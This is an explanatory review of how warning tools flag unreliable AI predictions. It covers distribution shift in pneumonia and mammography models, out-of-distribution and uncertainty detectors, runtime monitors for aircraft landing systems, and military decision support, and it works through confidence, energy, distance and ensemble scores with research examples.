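# Warning people when an AI model is out of its depth: bias flags and uncertainty signals as decision aids

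## What a warning tool is and what it is meant to prevent

Many people now use the output of an AI model to make decisions. For example, a radiologist sees a software reading beside an X-ray, and a security analyst sees a risk score beside each login. The person who makes or approves the decision is the operator. The model is a decision aid, meaning that it supplies a prediction the operator is free to reject. A warning tool is additional software that alerts the operator when the model's output may be unreliable, or when the model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. It is meant to stop the operator from acting on a bad prediction that looks just like a good one.

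### A pneumonia model meets new patients

Suppose a hospital builds a model to find pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, on chest X-rays. The hospital collects X-rays of its own adult patients, all from one make of scanner, and labels each with a radiologist's verdict of pneumonia or no pneumonia. These images and verdicts are the training data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the verdicts as often as possible. For each new X-ray, the finished model returns a prediction and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 100% showing how strongly the model favours that prediction. The doctor on duty reads both and decides whether to treat.

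Then the hospital opens a children's ward and, in the same month, replaces one of its scanners. The model now receives images of small chests with different proportions, and adult images whose contrast and sharpness match nothing in the training data. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and it can arise without any change to the model. It can also occur when the inputs look the same but what they indicate has changed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, which is little cause for concern today but would have immediately suggested a coronavirus infection during the COVID-19 pandemic.

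Both halves of the invented case have real counterparts. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that used imaging models trained on adults to assess children, without adapting the models. Eighteen reported worse performance, and performance was worst in children aged two and under. One pneumonia model's AUC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A partial decline like this is harder to notice on the ward than a complete failure.

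Evidence on the new scanner comes from breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on mammograms from the British health service. The model marked 10.9% of women for recall on images from a newer machine and 6.3% on images from an older machine by the same manufacturer. The two machines scanned different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap. In 2023 the team ran the model silently at two London screening services, with a cut-off chosen on data from 2016. It marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The model still ranked cancers above healthy breasts well, but the cut-off was out of date and the team had to reset it.

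### Why a model answers when it has no basis to

A doctor handed an X-ray of a knee and asked about pneumonia would hand it back. An ordinary classifier has no way to do that. Its last step turns an internal score into a probability, often with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The formula converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 3 becomes 95% and a score of −3 becomes 5%, whether or not the picture shows a chest. Valdenegro-Toro traces the problem to the closed-set assumption, under which standard training treats the categories in the training data as the only ones that exist. A model trained on "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" therefore has to place a picture of a knee somewhere between the two.

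*A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) tested a widely used type of chest X-ray classifier on X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts, the kind of mix-up that occurs when hospital staff mislabel an image. The classifier rejected none of them, and its outputs distinguished chest X-rays from other images no better than chance (AUC 0.5).

Subtler cases are more worrying because the answer looks plausible. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial tool for adult chest X-rays on 958 children. One was a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the uppermost right rib. The software highlighted the right spot with a score of 73 out of 100 but misclassified it as consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, all lung findings. Those were the nearest matches among the ten findings it can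 report, which do not include bone tumour.

A high confidence score does not prove that the model has a basis for its answer. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which researchers corrupted test images more and more severely, and the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew as the corruption worsened. The score is least reliable on unfamiliar images, where the doctor needs it most.

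A model's error can harm patients other than the one being assessed. Wollek and colleagues point out that if a hospital uses the model to sort its queue, a confident false finding pushes people with urgent conditions further back. Laborie and colleagues describe the opposite error, citing a public warning by American radiologists in 2022 that sorting tools trained on adults were giving important findings in children too low a priority.

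### Four steps, any of which can fail

A warning tool for the invented hospital would work in four steps. A detector scores each X-ray for how doubtful the model's output is. A threshold determines whether the score is high enough for a warning. If it is, a message appears, such as "This image differs from those the model was trained on". The doctor then responds by looking again, asking a colleague, or dismissing the message.

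A detector close to this one exists, at least in the laboratory. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024). They set its limits on adult chest X-rays and tested whether it could flag children's. It flagged 89.4% of the children's images and passed 89.1% of the adults'. Part of the difficulty was that the "children" ranged from infants to 18-year-olds, and an 18-year-old's chest looks much like an adult's. If a detector gives such an image an ordinary score, no later step can recover the warning.

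Someone has to choose the threshold for a warning. Zamzmi and colleagues raised a flag when an image's score lay more than three standard deviations from the average of the training images, and they note that one or two could also be used. A tighter limit catches more odd images but interrupts the doctor more often. Agarwal and colleagues' data show how large such trade-offs can be, although their threshold applied to the diagnosis itself and not to a warning. At the manufacturer's adult cut-off of 15, the software missed 25 of 200 children with a relevant finding and wrongly marked 134 of 758 without one. At 44.5, the cut-off that worked best overall for the children, it missed 40 and wrongly marked about 58.

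Even when a tool is right to warn, the warning can fail because of its timing or form. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone, whose automatic inspection fell from 90% to 50% reliability in bad weather. A gauge in the corner of the screen showed everyone the drone's reliability throughout. People who were relying on the drone too much continued to do so despite the gauge. Those who also received a cue at the moment of the bad choice, such as a red warning triangle or a falling tone, changed what they did.

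*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, written for computer security, treats a warning as a communication whose effect depends on how the person receiving it processes it at several stages. Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia support this. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) asked the doctors about alerts in electronic patient records, which concern matters like drug interactions, not AI models. The doctors did not see some alerts. They recognised others by their colour or title and closed them half-read, read them without considering whether they applied to the patient, or dismissed them out of habit.

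Each step depends on the one before it, so their success rates multiply. Suppose the detector and threshold together catch 89% of the children's X-rays, doctors notice 80% of the messages, and they take a proper second look at 70% of those they notice. Only about half of the children's X-rays then get a proper second look, and a hospital that knew only the 89% figure would overestimate how well its tool works.

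### Right and wrong warnings

The model's output is either right or wrong, and the tool either warns or stays silent. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The model is wrong | The model is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool warns** | Correct warning: the model misses a toddler's pneumonia, and the doctor sees a message | False alarm: the model reads a teenager's X-ray correctly, and the doctor sees a message anyway |
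| **The tool is silent** | Missed warning: the model misreads an image from the new scanner, and no message appears | Correct silence: the model reads an adult's X-ray correctly, and nothing interrupts the doctor |

The columns depend on whether the model is right, not on whether the image is unusual. Zamzmi and colleagues scored their detector on how well it told children from adults. By that measure, flagging the teenager's X-ray counts as a success, but for the doctor it is a false alarm.

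Missed warnings encourage over-trust, which is accepting a model's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. A doctor, for example, may take the absence of a warning as approval of the output. Psychologists call the tendency to over-trust automation bias. Under-trust is rejecting or ignoring output that should have been accepted. False alarms contribute to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after receiving many of them, especially false ones.

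Okamura and Yamada put over-trust in a form that one can check. Let $P_{auto}$ be the chance that the machine gets a task right and $P_{man}$ the chance that the person would get it right alone. Let $P_{trust}$ and $\hat{P}_{man}$ be the person's own estimates of those two chances. Over-trust occurs when

$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

Over-trust means that the person believes the machine is the better of the two when it is in fact worse. Under-trust is the opposite error, believing the machine is worse when it is better. Suppose the doctor in the invented hospital reads 85% of X-rays correctly, while the model manages 90% on adults and 70% on children. If she believes the model is the better reader, she is right to follow it for adults but over-trusts it for children, even though her belief has not changed. Distribution shift is hard for operators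 to handle because a habit justified by months of good results becomes a mistake without any visible sign.

*Between map and maze*, a review of how researchers write about trust in medical AI, questions the terms "overtrust" and "undertrust", noting that they presuppose a correct amount of trust for every system. The inequality gives that amount only where somebody has measured both success rates. A hospital that has just opened a children's ward, for example, has no figure for the model's accuracy there. Alert fatigue is also loosely defined. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review centred on patient-monitor alarms, found no agreed definition, though most of the publications it covers mention some mix of excessive or false alarms, dulled reactions, and late or inadequate responses.

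### Judging one case or many

Some warning tools assess a single case, such as the X-ray on the screen, and warn the doctor who is about to act on it. Others assess a pattern over many cases, and their warnings are more useful to whoever maintains the model, who can retrain it, reset a threshold or switch it off.

A pattern across many cases can be clear even when no single case looks alarming. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day. In the first month, at most 1% of the images were of the wrong kind; in the second, the share rose to between 2% and 4%. The three-standard-deviation rule, which did well on single images, worked poorly on daily averages because a few strange images barely change an average of 100. A running total of small deviations, which adds up slight daily excesses until they cross a limit, detected the change after one day. It also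 reacted quickly when the wrong images were children's chest X-rays, although in that run it had already raised several false flags before the change.

Live data are messier than a simulation with an abrupt change at day 30. At the London screening services, Kelly and colleagues found that the mix of women varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect. They reviewed recall rates after about two weeks and adjusted the cut-off, but at one of the two services the model still marked 10% of women for recall, compared with 4.7% for the first human reader.

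A bias flag warns that a model's errors or recommendations differ systematically between groups of people. The evidence for it comes from many cases, because one missed pneumonia in a girl can't show whether the model misses pneumonia more often in girls than in boys. But the operator who sees the flag is deciding about one patient or applicant, and has to work out what a fact about a group implies for that person.

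### The test a warning tool has to pass

A warning tool works if operators who receive its warnings decide better than operators who use the same model without them. The detector's accuracy is a separate question and much easier to study, since that takes only a collection of images and a computer. Zamzmi and colleagues did not give warnings to any doctors in their experiments, and they note that human readers already deal with wrong body parts and children's images in routine radiology. A radiologist who can already see that the patient is a young child may learn nothing from a warning about it.

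Better decisions mean fewer errors from both over-trust and under-trust. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision aids, treats the two as symmetric, so a tool gets no credit for replacing one with the other. In an invented example, a model misreads 40 of 200 children's X-rays. Without warnings, the doctor corrects 20 of the 40 errors but overrules 5 correct readings, which leaves 25 wrong decisions. With a detector that recognises every child and so flags all 200 images, she grows suspicious of everything. She corrects 30 errors but overrules 20 correct readings, which leaves 30 wrong decisions. A different tool flags only 50 images, 25 of which the model has misread. If the doctor now corrects 25 errors in all and overrules 8 correct readings, she makes 23 wrong decisions, fewer than with no tool, even though this detector missed three quarters of the children.

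## Unfamiliar inputs, uncertain predictions and wrong answers are different things

A detector that recognises every child's X-ray may still be poor at identifying the X-rays the model has misread. A prediction can be doubtful for five reasons: the input is unlike the training data, the input falls outside the approved operating conditions, the case itself is ambiguous, the model had too little data on similar cases, or the answer is wrong. Each of these problems can occur without the others, but they often occur together, which tempts people to use one as a sign of another.

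### Five kinds of doubt

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data. Researchers distinguish two forms. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. In a semantic shift, the content is new, as when a model built for chest images receives an image of a knee and has no suitable answer.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as daylight, dry roads or adult patients. A written specification, not a dataset, defines its boundary. The term comes from automated driving, where a car that warns its driver of poor visibility, as Teslas do, is checking one such condition. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the term to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more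 detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning part. Developers use the latter to choose training data and to monitor data in operation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) notes that carmakers describe the domain through driving scenarios, and proposes describing it for aircraft through the parameters of the data.

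An X-ray model approved only for adults is outside its domain when it receives a child's image, even if its training data included children. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between training data and intended domain. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images of runways they checked lay inside the landing approach they had specified.

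Uncertainty about the answer has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. A faint shadow at the base of a lung may be pneumonia or a little fluid, and if the image does not show which, training the model on more images will not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training. If the training data included only six patients with a rare fungal infection, several rules would fit those six equally well, and data from more patients would rule some of them out.

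Both can produce the same number on the screen. Suppose the hospital trains two versions of its model, and each gives a probability of pneumonia. On the faint shadow, both versions return 50%. On the fungal infection, one returns 95% and the other 5%, which also averages 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula for telling such cases apart:

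$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\Theta$ is the version of the model, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over versions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess between two answers and 0 for certainty. The epistemic term $I$ is the total uncertainty minus the versions' average uncertainty, so it measures how much their predictions differ. The total is 1 bit for both patients. For the patient with the shadow, all of it is aleatoric. For the patient with the infection, each version's prediction is nearly certain, at 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits are epistemic. A doctor might order another test for the shadow, and ask a colleague who has seen the disease about the infection.

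An answer is wrong if it differs from the truth, however familiar the input and however confident the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turn this into a definition. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer, the model's scope is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and every other input is out of scope. Scope belongs to one particular model. Two models trained on the same X-rays share a training distribution, but they usually make different mistakes and so have different scopes.

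Familiarity and correctness can combine in four ways. The X-rays in this table are invented.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An adult, the usual scanner, an obvious pneumonia that the model reports | An adult, the usual scanner, a pneumonia partly hidden behind the heart; the model reports "no pneumonia" with 97% confidence |
| **Unfamiliar input** | An adult on the new scanner, with odd contrast but clear lungs that the model reads correctly | An infant whose thymus, a gland that is normally large at that age, the model mistakes for pneumonia |

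The pneumonia behind the heart is the hardest case for a warning tool. The image is ordinary and the model is confident, so a detector that looks for unfamiliarity or uncertainty has no signal to detect.

### The argument for judging detectors by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing detectors against the wrong target. They write about "runtime monitors", which combine a detector with a threshold and automatically reject doubtful predictions, but the argument applies equally to a tool that warns a person.

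1. The purpose of a detector is to stop the model's wrong answers before they do harm.
2. Finding unfamiliar inputs is a substitute for that purpose. It rests on the belief that what a model can handle matches what its training data contain.
3. The substitute has no clear boundary. When the researchers brightened photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. None of those steps is obviously the one at which the pictures become out-of-distribution.
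4. Even a perfect boundary would misplace some inputs. Models get some unfamiliar inputs right, and rejecting those throws away good predictions. They also get some familiar inputs wrong, and accepting those lets errors through.
5. Researchers can measure the real target directly, because they have labelled test images and can compare the model's answers with the labels.
6. They should therefore judge a detector by the errors it catches and the correct answers it leaves alone.

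The contrast in the third premise is smaller than it looks, because "wrong" sometimes needs a threshold too. Dario and colleagues' model draws a box around a runway. They counted the box as right only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered, whereas most applications accept 50%. An engineer can still work out a threshold from what a safe landing requires, but there is no obvious equivalent for deciding when an input is "unlike the training data".

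To test the fourth premise, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a model fail. They tested two models on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios. In most scenarios with new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed more on altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

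The figure could be far worse than 7% in a hospital, because the experiments mixed in whole datasets of unfamiliar images and real departments see few such images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show the wrong body part and the model misreads 10% of the other 980. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch the 20 errors on the wrong body part but miss all 98 misread X-rays among the rest.

Which detector performed best also depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing detectors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images, so a buyer who saw only the usual test results might have passed it over. The focus on errors also led to a small improvement. Developers normally fit a detector to all the training data as examples of safe inputs, including images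 that the finished model gets wrong. Leaving those images out takes almost no extra work, and it raised the share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while its warning precision stayed at about 68%.

### Detectors that miss the unfamiliar too

Li and colleagues accept that recognising unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile, but argue that the most popular detectors are unsuited to it. These detectors take their scores from a classifier that has learned only to tell its own categories apart. Some measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is between its categories, but neither measurement shows whether the image came from a different source than the training images.

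In one experiment, a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector picked out the dogs barely better than chance (AUC 0.537).

A model's uncertainty did not reliably show whether an image was unfamiliar. Models made uncertain predictions about ordinary photographs containing several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training images, and detectors could barely separate them from truly unfamiliar images (AUC about 0.6). Models also often made confident predictions about unfamiliar images without any basis for them. A threshold that let through 95% of familiar images also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models.

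Epistemic uncertainty alone is also not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited chest X-rays, a model's uncertainty about its own parameters would vanish, but hospitals would still occasionally send it a knee X-ray. Li and colleagues observed this effect on a small scale when detection of unfamiliar images got worse as they added training pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks.

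Adding a category for "anything else" is not enough either. Researchers trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since those resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They advise deciding first whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A hospital with a new scanner would usually rather have a model that reads the new images correctly than one that flags them, and the two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a model to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures dropped by more than 10%.

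### Why unfamiliarity may still be worth measuring

The best reply to Guérin and colleagues concerns their fifth premise. Researchers can count errors on a labelled test set, though it covers only conditions that somebody foresaw. A hospital cannot count errors on this morning's X-rays, because nobody has established the right answers yet. Dario and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, call the model's scope "purely theoretical" because drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues themselves work with detectors built without examples of errors. By contrast, software can measure how far an image departs from the training data as soon as the image arrives, without a diagnosis.

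This doesn't undermine the main recommendation, because Guérin and colleagues are discussing how to test a detector before use, and they advise including unfamiliar images in the test. The reply is still a reason to keep a detector of unfamiliar inputs in the finished tool, in case the tool is used in conditions missing from every labelled set.

### Three checks on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues measured how much protection three checks give a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft. The first tests whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain by comparing its position and angle with the specified approach. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with their usual range in the training data. The third looks for unusual internal features after the model has processed the image. On 2,212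 synthetic images of 79 new runways, the model was wrong 20.2% of the time.

| Check | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

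Together the checks caught about half the errors, but they also rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily. A more serious problem is that the checks for operating conditions and unfamiliar images had a warning precision barely above 20% (last column, calculated from the other figures). Rejecting images at random would have given 20%, because the model was wrong that often. On ordinary approaches, these checks were therefore almost no guide to error.

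The result reversed when the researchers degraded the images. Under strong blur, the model was wrong on 62% of them. The image check caught all of those errors, but it did so by rejecting every image, including the 38% that the model got right. The internal check caught about a fifth of the errors. Under the heaviest noise it caught only 6%, probably because it relies on features from the same model that the noise had disrupted. Dario and colleagues suggest that rejecting every image may be acceptable for rare conditions, but they conclude that the checks still reject too many good predictions for safety-critical systems.

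In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) read EASA's guidance as naming three things to monitor in operation: the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Engineers already have methods for monitoring the input, such as checking operating conditions, and the output, such as estimating uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues set out to build a check on the internal representation.

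One study examined a model that locates the corners of a runway. It broke the model's internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns and compared how often each occurred in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Patterns about equally common in all four sources, such as runway edges, counted as content, while those concentrated in one or two, such as a colour palette, counted as style. A simple classifier then learned which patterns must be present for a prediction to be worth keeping. It selected 34 patterns, 78% of them content, and reached an AUC of 0.96.

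The score is high, but the test was easy because the inputs to reject were crops with all four runway corners missing. It does not show whether the check would detect a corner that the model has misplaced when the runway is in view. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the expected patterns, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it for any input the model gets wrong. These definitions differ because an image can activate all the expected patterns and still produce a wrong answer.

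The European rules are still being developed. EASA (2026) told a September conference of aviation authorities that it had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

### When an enemy changes the conditions

Military decision-support systems help commanders interpret a battlefield, choose a course of action or predict what will happen next. Their outputs are harder to judge right or wrong than a runway's predicted location, and their errors can come from an enemy's deliberate deception as well as from natural conditions such as fog.

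Part of the difficulty is ordinary distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. An adversary also changes the data on purpose, by hiding its rarest and most valuable capabilities and by deception. Successful deception makes an unfamiliar situation look familiar. If a column of decoys resembles the real columns in the training data, the model misidentifies it with high confidence, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs gives the image a normal score.

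Familiar data can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* cites reports that frequent changes of phone number have been used, along with other indicators, to mark people in Gaza as combatants. Civilians there also change numbers often, because military operations leave them without phones or service. The same article objects to calling a system's output wrong. It argues that software that labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun has followed its programming, and that the fault lies with the humans who act on the label. That is a reasonable point about legal responsibility, but an operator still needs a word for a label that does not match the child, and "wrong" in Guérin and colleagues' sense assigns no blame.

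No amount of training data could settle some questions. Probasco and colleagues compare them to tossing a coin. After enough tosses, one can be almost certain that the chance of heads is 50% and still not know how the next toss will land. They put "Where will the enemies move?" in this class. An opponent is arguably harder to predict than a coin, since it can change its habits once it suspects that someone is predicting them. Past cases are also scarce. Probasco and colleagues count hundreds of uprisings at most, far fewer than weather events, so epistemic uncertainty is high too.

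It is also difficult to judge a detector by the errors it catches, because some predictions can't be labeled right or wrong with confidence. Suppose a system predicts an attack, the commander reinforces the position, and no attack comes. The prediction may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy.

Written limits on use do not depend on such labels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system. These limits amount to an operational design domain that commanders can revise as the fighting changes. Probasco and colleagues would also rather a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators than display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The report of past cases also prompts the commander to ask how many there were. If unrest followed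 in nine out of ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, assuming that nobody is faking the indicators.

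## How software detects that a prediction is unreliable

Developers can compute a detector's score from the model's final output, from the features inside the model, from the answers of several models, or from the image alone. Most of these methods suit classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Free text from a language model requires other signals.

### Confidence and energy

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two answers, turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

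$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector subtracts the highest probability from 1:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

One simple uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer, so an X-ray whose top answer has a probability of 97% scores 0.03, and one at 55% scores 0.45. Calculating the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. A common alternative is the entropy of all the probabilities, but the choice can make very little difference. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ranked 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles by both scores and got almost exactly the same order.

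A classifier's probabilities can be too high and still rank cases usefully. In one sample, Gogulapati's classifier had an average confidence of 98% but got 92% of the images right. On the test images, the highest class probability for each image separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.92. Poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and how often the model is right, is a bigger problem for an operator who reads the percentage than for a threshold that depends only on the ranking.

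Softmax discards some information, because only the differences between raw scores affect the result. Suppose the pneumonia model gives an ordinary X-ray raw scores of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, and gives a strange image scores of 1 and −2. The difference is 3 both times, so the probability of pneumonia is 95% both times. The energy score keeps the overall size of the raw scores:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

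Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature. With $T = 1$, the ordinary X-ray has an energy of −4.05 and the strange image −1.05. Higher energy means weaker evidence for every answer, so this detector would rank the strange image as more doubtful.

Both scores fail when an unfamiliar image strongly resembles one of the model's categories. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to name the instrument visible in video frames from gallbladder operations. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on frames like those in its training data and 94% on frames from kidney operations on pigs, which showed robotic instruments it had not been trained on. For detecting the pig frames, the highest probability had an AUC of 0.35 and energy had an AUC of 0.14. Values this far below 0.5 mean that both scores usually rated the unfamiliar frames as more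 reliable than the familiar ones.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network condenses an image into a list of internal features (512 numbers in Gogulapati's case) before it produces its raw scores. A distance-based detector treats each list as a position in space and measures how far a new image lies from the training images.

The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training images and finds the distance from the new image to the $k$-th closest of them:

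$$s(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

In this formula, $h(x)$ is the new image's list of features and $h_{(k)}$ is the list for the $k$-th closest training image. Using, for example, the tenth closest image instead of the closest prevents one unusual training image from making every image near it look familiar. The method needs access to the model's internals and to features from its training data, which a hospital that bought the model may not have.

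The Mahalanobis method stores only the average position $\mu_c$ of each category and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

$$s(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose two features tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average on both lies at a distance of 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other lies at a distance of 8.9, because training images almost never combine the values that way.

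A badly designed distance can miss an outlier even in a very simple model. van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, explain the idea to doctors with a model that sorts tumours of the thymus into high and low risk. It uses two measurements, roundness and brightness, and 100 training patients. Their uncertainty score is

$$U = D_{\text{same}} \times \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{other}}}$$

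where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the nearest training patient with the predicted label and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest one with the other label. A patient at a distance of 1 from both groups scores 1. A patient at 3 from one group and 12 from the other scores 0.75, which looks safer, although no training patient is anywhere near. van Daalen and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and suggest that a better measure would take more account of empty regions.

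Larger networks also learn features that mainly describe what their task requires, which is the problem Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs. Gutbrod and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognise frames with moderate surgical smoke. The classifier bases its answers on the instruments, so smoke elsewhere in the picture barely changed its features. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.24 and Mahalanobis distance 0.38.

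One remedy is to measure distance in the network's earlier layers as well, where features still describe edges, shapes and colours. A Mahalanobis detector that combines all the layers was the best of the 24 detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues compared. It needs examples of unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. Even this detector scored only 0.46 on moderate smoke.

### Disagreement between models

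An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If their answers to a case differ, at least some of them must be guessing. The usual score is the epistemic term from the entropy formula, which is the entropy of the models' average prediction $\bar{p}$ minus the average entropy of their $M$ separate predictions $p_m$:

$$s(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Training several models multiplies the computing cost.

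In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise cancer in lumps in the thyroid gland, using the same images but different random starting numbers. On 5,000 images, disagreement between the networks was worse at finding errors than the highest probability in their averaged prediction. Averaged over every possible threshold, 4.5% of the predictions accepted using disagreement were wrong, compared with 3.1% using the highest probability. This is probably because disagreement can be low on ambiguous images such as the faint shadow. If all five networks return 50%, the disagreement score is 0, even though about half of such predictions will be wrong.

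Models trained on the same data can also share a mistake. If the training set contained no bone tumours, all five may confidently label one a lung finding. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running a single network many times while randomly switching off some of its features. In the medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, it detected unfamiliar images no better than one ordinary run of the same network (AUC 0.53 for both).

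### Checks on the image itself

A tool can inspect an image before the model processes it. The simplest check, like the one on the runway images, looks at a property $q$ such as brightness. Its score can be the number of standard deviations $\sigma$ between the image and the training average $\mu$:

$$s(x) = \frac{|q(x) - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

A tool could also read the information stored with the image, such as the scanner's make or the patient's age, and compare it with the approved conditions.

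Dario and colleagues describe a more elaborate check that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. An autoencoder trained on chest X-rays should rebuild a chest X-ray well but a knee X-ray badly.

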